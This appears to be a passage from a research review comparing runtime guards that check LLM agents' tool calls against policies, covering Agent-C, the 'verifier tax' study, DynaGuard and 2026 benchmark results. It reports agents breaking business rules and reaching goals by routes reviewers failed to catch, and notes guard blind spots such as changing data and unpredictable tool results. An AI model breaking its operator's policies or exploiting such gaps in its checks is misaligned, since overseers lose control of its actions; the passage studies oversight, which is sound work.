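Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which applies an SMT solver to each tool call as the language model produces it. One of its rules for a shop's agent is that before the agent reads an order, an earlier call must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C enforces such rules as follows:

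1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and asks the solver whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
4. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards it and the language model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C reports an error to the model and doesn't run the call.

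Agent-C can rewind the text and regenerate only the faulty call when it uses an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It has to send the whole request again when it uses models such as Claude and GPT-5, which run on their developers' servers.

The third step lets Agent-C take some account of later actions. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent can still close it later. But the solver uses only the rules and the record so far, so it can't predict what the tools will do. If a rule required a new booking after every cancellation, Agent-C would let the agent cancel a flight even if no other flight had a free seat.

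The team tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent finished correctly without breaking any rules.

| Model | Shop, no guard | Shop, Agent-C | Airline, no guard | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
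| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every task. Without it, they did so in 23% to 93% of tasks. Perfect compliance is expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C permits keeps the record within the rules it enforces. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, although some of the gains for Claude and GPT-5 are small enough to be due to chance. In one airline test with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks than Agent-C (38.7%), but the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of tasks.

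Agent-C's proof assumes that no other program changes the data that the agent's tools use. A real shop's database changes constantly, so an order could change after the agent looks it up and before it makes the tool call. Agent-C made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower on ordinary tasks.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result on the same benchmark, based on 2,970 runs with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded versions, the same model acted as the agent and reviewed each proposed action. After a rejection, the agent could try again up to three times.

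As mentioned earlier, this study found that agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even when up to 94% of rule-breaking actions were blocked. The table compares agents without a reviewer to agents whose reviewer had the written policy.

| Model and setting | Correct, no reviewer | Safe and correct, no reviewer | Correct, reviewer | Safe and correct, reviewer |
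|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The gap between the second and third columns explains most of the result. The agents rarely finished a task safely even without a reviewer, and adding one changed little. Broadly, they kept reaching their goals in ways that broke rules the reviewer didn't enforce effectively. Dantas and colleagues say that enforcement reduced the rate of safe success, but in these figures the rate stayed the same or rose slightly.

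The "tax" is clearer in the amount of text processed, as agents with a reviewer processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much as those without one. Reviewed agents also recovered poorly from rejections, especially when there were tool errors too. Reviewed runs ended correctly 21.3% of the time when they had no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when they had only rejections, and 7.7% when they had both.

### Why did Agent-C do better?

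Model strength can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model Sah and colleagues used, yet with Agent-C it finished 42% of the shop tasks within the rules.

The type of checker probably matters more. Agent-C applies exact rules to actual data, while the reviewer in the other study was a small language model reading instructions. Kamath and colleagues also tested a guard of the second type, DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each action. On the shop tasks, DynaGuard lowered Qwen3-32B's rate of safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. DynaGuard also lowered the rate for the two smaller Qwen3 models on the shop tasks, but on the airline tasks it made little difference or helped.

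The studies also counted violations differently. Kamath and colleagues measured compliance with policies they had already written as formal rules for Agent-C. Sah and colleagues used a separate audit, which could find problems their reviewer had missed. Sah and colleagues also ran their simulated customers on a much smaller language model, which may have made the tasks harder to finish. Without a test of both guards under the same audit, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

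### Do newer models show the same problem?

Nobody seems to have repeated the verifier-tax experiment with the same audit and stronger models, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating, "Very Low". However, several 2026 tests on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, mostly suggest that a guard need not reduce an agent's performance much.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models released in 2026, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. The agents carried out at least 33 actions forbidden by the formal policy when they had no guard, and none when they had one. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused an action, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop to 70.9% was not statistically significant. The largest model, however, did worse with hints than with refusals alone.

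*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a guard that checks each change to the airline's database against the current data. In 100 runs, the agent made no changes that broke the rules. The guard also allowed all 49 of the changes in the benchmark's correct solutions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which exact checks before each action improved safety and task success, because they prevented mistakes that the agent could not later repair.

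The benchmark may explain part of this. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench as requests the agent should refuse. On those tasks, blocking a forbidden change helps produce the correct result. In a business where nearly all requests are legitimate, a guard would have fewer chances to improve the success rate and more chances to interfere with legitimate requests.

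In a second test, Sankar and colleagues used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks, which didn't require changing any data, were unaffected.

Stronger models still need some kind of check. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents establish everything they need to know before taking an action with serious consequences. The best of ten configurations, which used a Claude 5 model, handled 67.2% of cases correctly.
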